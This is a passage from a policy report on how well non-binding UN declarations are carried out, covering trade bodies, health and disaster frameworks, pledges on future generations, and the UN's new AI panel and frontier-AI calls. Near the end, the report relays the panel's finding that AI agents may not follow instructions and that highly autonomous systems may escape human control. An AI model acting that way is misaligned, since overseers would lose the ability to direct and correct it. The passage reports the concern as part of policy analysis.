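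Other evidence on non-binding promises is discouraging. In 2010 WHO's members adopted a code that discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* reports that most people interviewed in four rich countries four years later said the code had not significantly changed policy. Most people interviewed 11 months after its adoption had said the same. Table.Media's *WRI* (2023) reports that the World Resources Institute, an American research group, examined more than 90 climate alliances between governments and found that they helped members share knowledge but rarely led to measures that cut emissions.

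Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested pledges, fines and peer evaluation on volunteers, separately and together, in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*. The voluntary agreements did not reduce emissions. The volunteers had no voters or budgets to worry about, so the experiment is only suggestive.

### Organisations that survive without working

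Governments usually create the bodies they promise, but a body can go on meeting for decades without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured how often this happens. She studied 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members, with data from 1948 to 2013, and put them in three groups:

- **Alive** (52 per cent). The organisation was active, and its members traded at least as much with each other as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance and other basic facts.
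- **Zombie** (38 per cent). The organisation was active, but its members traded less than predicted.
- **Dead** (10 per cent). The standard yearbook of international organisations listed it as inactive or not at all.

The test is crude, because war or bad roads can hold back trade even when the organisation is good. Even so, for every organisation that ceased to exist, nearly four carried on without visible progress.

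Gray's explanation is that organisations do better when they can attract capable staff and let them act without asking governments at every step. Her example is CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation based in Guyana. Guyana was relatively well off when the organisation began, but it became poor and its capital became violent, and CARICOM struggled to fill its senior posts.

In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) is less critical of stagnant organisations, arguing that continued meetings can preserve legal authority and experience until governments want to use them again. The argument is reasonable, but supporters could use it to excuse almost any dormant body.

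### The eight cases side by side

The table lists the features of each case and what followed. "Forum" is the High-Level Political Forum that governments promised at Rio+20, and "Health" covers the declarations on HIV, tuberculosis, drug-resistant infections and pandemics.

| | UNESCO 1997 | Millennium goals | 2005 summit | Human Rights Council | Peacebuilding Commission | Forum | Health | UN75 |
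|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Each government | Each government and donors | Mixed | General Assembly | Assembly and Security Council | General Assembly | Each government and donors | Mostly each government |
| Number and date | Neither | Both | Both for a few promises | Date | Date | Date | Both for HIV and tuberculosis | Date for one report |
| Money | None | Large in health | Mixed | UN budget, short of cash | Small fund, short of cash | Almost none new | Large for HIV, now falling | None |
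| Responsible body | UNESCO, for publicity | UN agencies and health funds | Varied | The Council and UN rights office | The Commission and its office | UN economic department | WHO and UNAIDS | Secretary-General, for the report |
| Independent measurement | None | Good for many targets | Patchy | UN experts and campaigners | Occasional outside reviews | Mostly governments' own reports | Good for HIV and tuberculosis | None |
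| Review clause | No | Yes | For some promises | For its status | Every five years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Organised supporters | Petition before adoption | Strong in health | Varied | Strong | Few | Many groups, little leverage | Strongest for HIV | Few |
| Major powers | Little interest | Mostly supportive | Divided | US opposed, then in and out | Kept control; US has left | Supportive, then US hostile | US paid most, now opposed | Supportive |
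| Delivery | Text and publicity | Some targets met | 14 of 22 promises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few targets met | Report on time |
| Use | A few citations | Clear in health | Varied | Clear | Limited | Limited | Clear for HIV | Led to the 2024 summit |
| Effect | None found | Probable for child survival | Mostly unknown | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Hard to separate from money | None found |

Eight declarations are too few to isolate the influence of any one feature. Comparisons within a single declaration are more reliable, because the same governments adopted all of its promises on the same day. In 2005 they promised seven new bodies and created them all, but reached only one of three numerical targets. The difference is probably due to who had to act, which fits Dobson's finding that G7 members score best on cheap actions within their control.

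The 2018 tuberculosis targets allow an even closer comparison. Those for preventive treatment all had a number, a date, yearly counts by WHO and a later review, yet governments far exceeded the target for people with HIV and reached only a tenth of the target for patients' older relatives. Clinics and a funded programme already existed for people with HIV but not for the relatives. Jolly saw the same contrast between immunisation, which UNICEF adopted as its own, and the neglected nutrition goals.

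Review clauses do less than their supporters hope. The Peacebuilding Commission has had four reviews and still lacks influence and money, and countries' reports to the Forum have seldom led to major reforms. Hoffman likewise found that oversight and transparency alone did not make treaties more effective. Reporting was more useful on HIV, where donors and activists could act on the figures.

Supporters help most when they can demand something specific. The campaign behind UNESCO's declaration collected millions of signatures, probably more than any other campaign in the table, but the text governments adopted had no numerical target, deadline or funding. HIV activists could point to a price, a spending target and a count of people on treatment.

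A major power's opposition seems to matter more for funding than for creating a new body. The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council even though the United States voted against it. When the United States and other donors cut HIV funding in 2025, the Assembly could not replace the money by majority vote.

### Where the cases and the research disagree

The Toronto researchers found lower compliance with promises that name a date, but the strongest evidence of effect in the eight cases comes from the Millennium goals, nearly all of which had one. A date makes a promise harder to keep and failure easier to see, which lowers the compliance score, but it may also make governments try harder. A government that promises to "promote" child health will pass almost any test, while one that promises to cut child deaths by two thirds may fail after cutting them by half. A date should therefore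 lower the estimated chance that governments will keep a promise, but it may raise the estimate of how much they will do.

The cases also seem to contradict Hoffman's finding on enforcement. Child survival improved much faster after the Millennium targets were agreed, even though the negotiating forum was very large and nobody could punish a government for missing a target. However, Hoffman's team considered only studies that tried to measure a treaty's effect, and the best work on the Millennium goals does not test whether the goals caused the improvement. By that standard, the goals might have no proven effect either. The risk of losing funding may also have served as partial enforcement, because governments that mismanaged a Global Fund grant could lose the next one.

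In both the research and the cases, strong wording goes with delivery. At Rio+20 governments wrote that they "decide to establish" the Forum, and they established it. They replaced a proposal for a high commissioner for future generations with a request for a report, and no commissioner followed. But the strong wording may only reflect what governments had already agreed.

### A forecast from a few cases

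Suppose governments had promised five new bodies and created all five. A forecast of 100 per cent for the sixth would be overconfident after so few cases. Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out a more cautious answer. If something has succeeded *k* times in *n* attempts, his rule of succession puts the chance of success next time at

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For five successes out of five, the estimate is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. This equals the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

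The formula follows from assuming, before seeing any results, that every success rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of five successes in a row is *p*⁵, which averages 1/6 over all values of *p*. The chance of six in a row is *p*⁶, which averages 1/7. The chance of a sixth success after five is therefore (1/7) / (1/6) = 6/7. On the same assumption, five successes give a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is above 61 per cent, so the true rate remains quite uncertain.

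| Kind of promise | Record | Estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Create a body (2005 summit) | 7 of 7 | 8/9 = 89 per cent |
| Create a body (with three later or doubtful cases) | 8 of 10 | 9/12 = 75 per cent |
| Hold further talks (2005 summit) | 6 of 10 | 7/12 = 58 per cent |
| Reach a number by a date (four cases) | 5 of 24 | 6/26 = 23 per cent |

The three extra bodies are the Forum, which governments created; the panel on drug-resistant infections, which is overdue; and the World Solidarity Fund, which attracted little money. The 24 numerical targets are five Millennium targets, three from the 2005 summit, seven on HIV and nine on tuberculosis. Their success rate of 21 per cent is not far below the 29 per cent of Jolly's goals that earned his top grade.

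Laplace's rule treats cases as independent draws from the same pool, but these cases are related. All seven bodies in the first row came from one summit, under a Secretary-General who wanted UN reform and had already begun work on two of the bodies. If the summit counts as a single success, the estimate drops to 2/3, or 67 per cent. The tuberculosis targets also overlap, since the people treated include the children.

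The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Another common formula, (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1), gives 92 per cent after five successes instead of 86. The choice of cases can matter more than the choice of formula, as the fall from 89 to 75 per cent shows. These estimates cover only delivery. Nobody has checked all ten bodies for evidence that they changed what governments do, but the share that did would surely be lower.

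### Why the record may flatter governments

People write about declarations that led to something or failed conspicuously. The General Assembly adopts hundreds of resolutions a year, and most leave no trace that a researcher would notice. The Toronto scores have a similar weakness, because analysts choose promises that represent a summit's main priorities, say 20 from a list of 148, and leaders probably try harder on those than on the rest.

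Useful features also tend to appear together. The response to HIV had dated targets, money, a dedicated agency, good data and determined activists at about the same time. Alarm about the epidemic probably produced most of them. If governments gave a neglected subject a dated target but none of the rest, the HIV record would be a poor guide to what would happen.

The hardest problem is that governments may promise only what they already intend to do. Gray cites several scholars who argue that states join organisations whose rules they would have followed anyway. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, makes a related criticism of environmental treaties, which mostly use soft measures or none to ensure compliance. He thinks the evidence for this approach is misleading and does not apply to global warming.

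If these scholars are right, a good record of keeping easy promises is little evidence that governments will keep hard ones. The 2005 bodies fit this argument well, but the improvement in child survival fits it less well, because few governments had firm plans in 2000 for what they later did.

### From consensus to votes

Most of the promises in these cases come from texts that governments adopted by consensus, once the normal way to adopt a declaration. Votes are becoming more common, with recent ones on sustainable development, chronic diseases, HIV and pandemics. In the Assembly's committee on social and human rights questions, nearly three quarters of proposals went to a vote in late 2025.

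Much of the change comes from the United States. When it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals in March 2025, it said it "will no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course", according to the online magazine Meer. UN resolutions on many subjects reaffirm the goals, so this policy alone can force a vote on an otherwise uncontroversial text. Russia, Israel, Argentina and others have also voted against texts that most governments supported. But the change is not complete. In November 2025 governments adopted the peacebuilding resolutions without opposition, and in July 2026 they settled the status of the Human Rights Council and adopted the Forum's declaration without a vote on either text as a whole.

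Votes affect the four kinds of promise differently. A majority can still create a body, as it did with the Human Rights Council, and may give it a stronger mandate because negotiators don't have to satisfy every objector. Numerical targets are more vulnerable, especially if the governments that vote against them are the ones expected to pay. Talks can go ahead without a major power, but any resulting treaty may not cover the country that matters most. General principles may be affected least in practice because they require so little.

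The estimates from Laplace's rule are therefore less reliable for texts that governments adopt by vote. But some of the new votes may only reveal disagreements that consensus used to hide. Governments also sometimes reverse their opposition. The four that voted against the declaration on indigenous peoples in 2007 had all endorsed it by the end of 2010.

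## What the record predicts for pledges on future generations and catastrophic risk

In 2024 governments stated principles on future generations and catastrophic risk and scheduled more talks, but they set no numerical target and promised no new body. The record of earlier declarations suggests that they will hold the scheduled meetings and change little else. Events up to the end of 2026 mostly fit that prediction.

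### Two years after the summit

In October 2024, two weeks after the summit, the UN's head of policy, Guy Ryder, announced that Secretary-General António Guterres would appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations "in the coming weeks". Many observers had assumed the idea had been dropped, according to United Nations University, the UN's research arm. Guterres has not appointed anyone. Tilbury reports that the General Assembly's budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025 and that the proposed 2026 budget left it out. *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page from the UN's online tracker for the declaration, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and its reform programme, UN80.

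*A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, by SOIF, a British group that promotes long-term policymaking, suggests that philanthropists pay for the envoy. That would bypass the budget committee, but governments could easily ignore an envoy they had neither requested nor funded.

Less visible work inside the UN is also behind schedule. Officials planned a network of staff responsible for future generations in every UN agency, with a first meeting in early 2026, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 31*. Tilbury still called the network "incoming" that August. Officials had begun to list the UN's foresight skills, but the United Nations' *Paragraph 30* shows they had not started helping governments use them. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the declaration, have formed a group of governments that presses for more action.

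There is little evidence of national measures. IISD reports that several governments gave examples at an Assembly meeting on the Pact in July 2026. SOIF points to a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate and citizen-led debates in Norway about the country's wealth, but it is unclear whether the declaration prompted either. The guardians of future generations that United Nations University describes in Wales, Hungary and Finland all predate the declaration. No national law is known to be based on it.

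The European Commission has gone further, adopting a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026 that it presents as a contribution to the Pact. The strategy adds an existing check on how major proposals affect young people to the standard rules for drafting EU policy, and commits the Commission to an index of inequality between generations. Tilbury credits the EU with turning the declaration into a strategy and a named commissioner within 18 months, but the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised a commissioner for intergenerational fairness in July 2024, two months before the summit. Much of the strategy also concerns people already alive, including their housing, jobs and schooling.

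Preparations for the 2028 review have started slowly. UN officials were supposed to begin collecting material for the Secretary-General's report by 31 March 2026, but the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)* listed the task as "not started", though they still have time. The European Commission plans its own progress report for early 2028. According to allAfrica, Kenya's president, William Ruto, has proposed a single African report on the Pact.

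Progress on the wider Pact is mixed. *Turning the Pact for the Future into SDG Action* (Snyder and Yusuf) assessed 452 indicators and found substantive progress on 29 per cent, minimal progress on 27 per cent, none on 30 per cent and regression on 14 per cent. Many of these indicators would have moved without the Pact. The full study, in *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), counts a rise in the World Bank's climate finance from $38.6 billion to $39.2 billion as minimal progress.

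### The Sendai Framework

The closest precedent for pledges on catastrophic risk is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a non-binding agreement that governments adopted in Japan in March 2015. It replaced the Hyogo Framework, which governments had adopted in January 2005, less than four weeks after a tsunami killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The Hyogo Framework listed five priorities but set no targets for reducing losses, and governments rated their own progress from one to five. The Sendai Framework added seven global targets.

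| Target | Promise | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A. Deaths | Fewer per 100,000 people by 2030 | About halved, leaving out Covid-19 |
| B. People affected | Fewer per 100,000 people by 2030 | Up from 1,147 to 2,066 a year |
| C. Economic losses | Lower relative to world output by 2030 | Off track |
| D. Infrastructure | Less damage and disruption by 2030 | Off track |
| E. Plans | More national and local strategies by 2020 | 141 countries report a national one, 116 report local ones |
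| F. Aid | More help for developing countries by 2030 | Prevention received about 0.5 per cent of aid in the 2010s |
| G. Early warning | Much wider access by 2030 | 125 countries report a system |

Governments report through an online system, the Sendai Framework Monitor, which opened in 2018. After a disaster, national officials count losses such as deaths, injuries and damaged homes, and enter the totals under 38 common indicators. The UN compares averages over about a decade, so that one bad year does not decide the result. Reporting is voluntary and nobody audits the figures. The targets also lack numbers. Governments promised to reduce deaths "substantially", so they could claim success after almost any clear fall.

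As with the health declarations, governments have done better at preparing than at reducing most kinds of harm. The counts of plans and warning systems come from the *Sendai Framework Monitor* (2026), published by the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR. UN DESA's *From Risk to Resilience* reports that the number of countries with each has roughly doubled. In July 2026 the head of UNDRR said that the world remained off track on people affected, economic losses and infrastructure (UNDRR (2026)). The figure for people affected was 80 per cent higher in 2012–2021 than in 2005–2014, according to the UN's midterm review, as reproduced in WFUNA (2025). Some of that rise may come from fuller reporting.

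The fall in deaths is the best result, but it is hard to attribute to the framework. UNDRR finds that disaster mortality is six times lower in countries with comprehensive warning systems. Those countries also tend to be better governed, as UNDRR notes, and would probably lose fewer people anyway. In Bangladesh, the improvement began long before either framework, when the country started training volunteers and building shelters in the 1970s. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, another killed about 140,000 in 1991, and one of similar strength killed about 3,400 in 2007.

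### Why extreme events are harder to measure

The Sendai Framework covers biological hazards, but the UN leaves Covid-19 out of its main figure for disaster deaths. That figure fell from a little under two deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2005–2014 to a little under one in 2012–2021. Governments reported about 5.4 million Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2021, which adds about seven deaths per 100,000 a year when averaged over ten years and 7.5 billion people. With those deaths included, the rate more than quadrupled between the two periods.

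The UN has a reasonable argument for leaving the pandemic out, because including it would hide any progress on floods and storms. But for catastrophic risk, one rare event can outweigh everything else, and most decades will not contain one. Luck affects even the figures that exclude the pandemic. Haiti's 2010 earthquake killed about 220,000 people by the government's count, enough to raise a decade's average by about 0.3 per 100,000. No earthquake or storm since then has killed nearly as many.

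A simple calculation shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that a pledge halves it to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then

- without the pledge: 0.99¹⁰ = 90 per cent;
- with the pledge: 0.995¹⁰ = 95 per cent.

Ten quiet years are therefore almost as likely if the pledge did nothing as if it worked. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds that the pledge worked by only 0.995 / 0.99, or about 1.005. It would take nearly 600 quiet years for the evidence to favour that view by 20 to 1. By contrast, a country that halved its deaths from yearly floods could usually detect the change within a few years.

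Researchers can instead count plans, stockpiles and exercises, much as the UN does under targets E and G, but such counts do not measure how much safer people are.

### No votes and no visible success

The people whom a pledge to future generations is meant to protect do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, lobby or protest for it. By contrast, the campaigners who pressed governments for HIV drugs included people who would die without them.

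On 24 September 2026, leaders approved the first UN declaration on sea-level rise, which affirms that countries losing land to the ocean will remain states (Anderson, 2026, *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise*). Like pledges on future generations, it is a promise about the distant future, but the low-lying countries it protects have ambassadors in New York and votes in the General Assembly. People not yet born depend on volunteers to speak for them, and the volunteers may disagree about what future people would want.

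This problem is less severe for catastrophic risk, since a nuclear war or a pandemic would kill living voters. But those voters cannot see a catastrophe that did not happen, so a minister who spends money on vaccine stocks this year may get no credit if the outbreak never comes. In a 2009 study of American elections and disaster spending, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

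Neglect is just as hard to see, because until an emergency arrives, a government that lets its stockpiles expire looks as safe as one that maintains them. A government that neglects its stockpiles therefore has little to fear from a review in 2028.

### Whether principles work slowly

Supporters of the declaration can reply that two years is far too short a test. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was also non-binding when governments adopted it in 1948. It influenced many national constitutions, and governments turned most of it into two treaties that came into force in 1976. Principles about future generations might likewise take effect through courts, national institutions and later treaties.

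Court rulings are the strongest evidence for this view. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030, and the government tightened its targets within months. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign that Pacific law students began and the island state of Vanuatu took up. In May 2026 the Assembly endorsed the opinion, over the opposition of some oil producers. Geo News' *UN adopts historic climate accountability resolution, paving way for climate justice* (2026) describes this as turning voluntary pledges into binding obligations. That overstates the change, since neither the opinion nor the resolution is binding.

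In both cases the judges relied mainly on existing law. The German court used a clause on future generations that parliament had added to the constitution in 1994, and the international court interpreted climate treaties and general international law. Living people or threatened countries had also pushed for both rulings. It is harder to imagine who would sue a government for preparing too little for an engineered pandemic, or what a court could order.

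The evidence on institutions and treaties is weaker. Wales, Hungary and Finland created their guardians for domestic reasons, and UN officials then cited such bodies as models, so influence seems to have run from countries to the UN. Forty years after the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, governments still have not finished the treaty version they began working on in 2018 (allAfrica, 2026). UNESCO's 1997 declaration was followed 27 years later by another non-binding declaration.

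Principles can therefore matter after a long delay, mainly when a country writes them into binding law and living people can go to court over them. That is a reason to expect the pledges to have more effect by 2035 than by 2028, though much less on weapons and pandemics than on climate.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2035

The probabilities below are this report's judgements. They are based on the estimates of 58 per cent for a promise of further talks and 75 to 89 per cent for a new body, adjusted for the details of each pledge.

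| Outcome | By end of 2028 | By end of 2035 | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments hold the meeting to review the declaration, with a report | 90% | 97% | A UN cash crisis, or a merger with the Pact's review |
| A Secretary-General appoints an envoy for future generations | 30% | 50% | Private money, or early support from the next Secretary-General |
| Ten countries adopt laws or binding rules that cite the declaration | 5% | 25% | Two or three such laws by 2028 |
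| Governments approve standing arrangements for global shocks | 10% | 30% | A new pandemic or worldwide food crisis |
| Governments agree on binding checks on biological weapons | 1% | 7% | An attack, or a deal between the United States, China and Russia |
| Nuclear powers set a timetable for disarmament | Under 1% | 1% | A near miss, or a large change in relations between them |
| Governments set a numerical target for preparing for global catastrophes | 2% | 15% | A draft target in the talks on goals after 2030 |
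| A treaty on future generations opens for signature | Under 1% | 3% | A formal mandate to negotiate one |
| A sound study credits the 2024 pledges with lowering catastrophic risk | Under 1% | 2% | Better methods for estimating rare risks |

The estimate for the review meeting is much higher than 58 per cent because governments need only attend. Several failures in that category were talks that had to produce an agreed text, while the scheduled reviews of peacebuilding and HIV all took place. The Assembly has until September 2029 to hold the meeting, so a short delay would not break the promise. A new text that every government accepts is much less likely, at perhaps 25 per cent, because Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment in 2024 and the United States has voted against several UN declarations since then.

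The figure for the envoy is lower than it would be for a new body because governments never promised an envoy and have already refused to fund one. The best chance is a change of leadership, as Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026 and a Secretary-General can appoint an envoy without a vote. But Goldberg's *Can the Next UN Secretary-General Restore the UN's Role as a Peacemaker?* reports that all seven candidates to succeed Guterres made peacemaking a priority, so an envoy for future generations may have to wait.

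The forecasts for pledges on weapons are low because these pledges have the worst record. Governments made no known progress on the nuclear conference they mentioned in 2000, and in 2005 they could not agree on any text about disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. On pandemics, the outcome depends more on whether governments finish their treaty than on the Pact.

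The best opportunity for a stronger promise will come after the review. The Sustainable Development Goals and the Sendai Framework both end in 2030, and governments will very probably replace them. Formal talks on replacing the goals begin in autumn 2027, according to *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030* (Koehler 2026). In the new agreements, governments could promise, for example, that a given share of countries will have a funded and tested pandemic plan by 2035. Officials could measure progress against that target, and campaigners could press governments to meet it.

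A disaster could change these forecasts faster than any negotiation. When a tsunami struck the Indian Ocean in December 2004, the region had no warning system, although scientists had long known how to build one. Governments had the first version working about 18 months later.

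## What the record predicts for the UN's AI panel, dialogue and further AI commitments

Governments have acted faster on their 2024 promises about AI than on those about future generations. They committed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and both were operating by July 2026. Earlier UN bodies of this kind have usually lasted, but they have rarely restrained a powerful industry. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading AI models, and neither government has promised to accept limits set through the UN.

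### From promise to first report

Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote, according to its records.

| Step | Date | Months after the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly creates the panel and dialogue | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
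| Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members | 12 February 2026 | 17 |
| Panel publishes a preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 21 |
| First dialogue meets in Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | 21 |
| Panel publishes a brief on loss of human control | 21 September 2026 | 24 |
| Second dialogue due in New York | 3–4 May 2027 | 31 |
| Governments due to review the Compact | September 2027 | 36 |

Consensus broke down over who should sit on the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 experts, two of them from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The United States then asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US delegate calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate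 and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to the Russian state. Newsday reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

The United States objected to the AI panel but did not stop it, just as it had not stopped the Human Rights Council twenty years earlier. The Assembly also helped by creating the AI panel itself, whereas it left the overdue panel on drug-resistant infections to other organisations.

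The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). In its preliminary report, the experts found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions. UN News' *'The science is here'* adds that they found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They also said that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

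The experts presented these findings at the dialogue in Geneva. Guterres set out four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, concluded in their September summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

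The September text on advanced AI was a thematic brief, a shorter document that the panel can publish between its annual reports. Guterres welcomed it the day it was released, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). That day several members also criticised how people in the industry talk about extinction. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, who said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

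### What the panel may and may not do

Under resolution 79/325, the panel's job is to summarise and analyse existing research. It may set up working groups, consult outside experts, and brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe what would happen if developers released a dangerous model but cannot tell governments to ban it. They must also leave out military AI. The resolution gives them no right to test a model or to demand information from a company or a government.

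The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Four of them work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These four know how the systems work, but their employers have a stake in the panel's conclusions. Funding is another weakness, since the UN must support the panel "within existing resources" and any extra money must come from voluntary donations.

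### What the climate panel did differently

The nearest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its scientists draft each report, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the scientists and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but a few delegations can delay or soften the text. A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years.

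The AI panel publishes reports every year without government approval. It can therefore work faster and more freely than the IPCC, but a government that dislikes its conclusions can ignore them more easily. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries refused any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules either, so they adopted a vague resolution. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

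The IPCC's first report led quickly to a treaty. The panel completed it in August 1990, and that December the Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention. Governments signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, although the scientists had written that it would probably take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. This is encouraging for the AI panel, whose subject is also uncertain.

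But the IPCC had advantages that the AI panel lacks. Governments already had a treaty in mind before the IPCC had published anything. In December 1988, the General Assembly asked it to suggest elements for a possible climate convention. The United States also joined the negotiations and ratified the resulting convention, whereas it objects to the AI panel's existence.

The 1992 convention set no binding limit on any country's emissions. The first such limits came in the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in February 2005. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China, as a developing country, had no limit under it. If AI followed the same timetable, starting from the preliminary report of July 2026, governments would sign a general treaty in May 2028 (after 22 months) and the first binding limits would take effect in January 2041 (after 174 months). Those limits might not cover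 the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

The IPCC is also the most successful example of its kind. A similar panel on biodiversity, founded in 2012, informed global targets that governments agreed to in 2022, but it has not led to a new treaty.

### What the internet forum predicts for the dialogue

The dialogue has more in common with the Internet Governance Forum. At a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005, governments argued about who should oversee the internet's system of names and addresses, which a private American organisation ran under a contract with the United States government. Many wanted international oversight, but the United States refused. The governments compromised by leaving the system as it was and asking the Secretary-General to convene a yearly forum with "no oversight function".

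The forum first met in Athens in 2006. The Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten years in 2015, and made it permanent in December 2025. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners take part, and many countries hold their own versions. But the forum does not negotiate agreements, and it is hard to name a law or policy that exists because of it. The American government did give up its contract in 2016, but for its own reasons, including a plan for private management dating from the 1990s and foreign anger over American surveillance.

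Like the forum, the AI dialogue is open to people outside government and ends with a summary by its chairs. It lasts at most two days a year. The chairs of its second session, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", a task the internet forum never had. Governments will use the result in their review of the Compact, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue. The talks give governments a reason to settle some of their differences before September 2027, but they also give the United States, or any other government that dislikes the process, an obvious opportunity to delay it.

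### The calls of autumn 2026

While these bodies were starting work, groups of leaders issued three non-binding calls outside the Assembly's formal negotiations.

The first came on 21 September from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, whose office published it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is about the most advanced AI systems, calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

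Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the call at its launch. Two months later, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories and that the call does not specify the thresholds.

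News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the proposal is still far from creating a comparable body. Both the United States and the Soviet Union supported the agency when it opened in 1957. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in, and they can weigh and count nuclear material. An AI model is much easier to copy or hide than a reactor, and the call does not commit even its signatories to let inspectors in.

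The second call followed a meeting that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held on 9 November. It contains more specific promises, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes:

- Developers undertake to disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down.
- Governments undertake to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
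- Both agree to develop a common framework for evaluation and to publish results that are not sensitive in a shared repository.

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands were the first to sign the call, along with ten companies and four research or campaign groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Sixteen companies, including five of these ten, had already signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, although the French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to bring together such commitments from companies.

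Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If the European Union adopted that rule, the call would have enforcement, the one feature that seemed to help in Hoffman's review of treaties.

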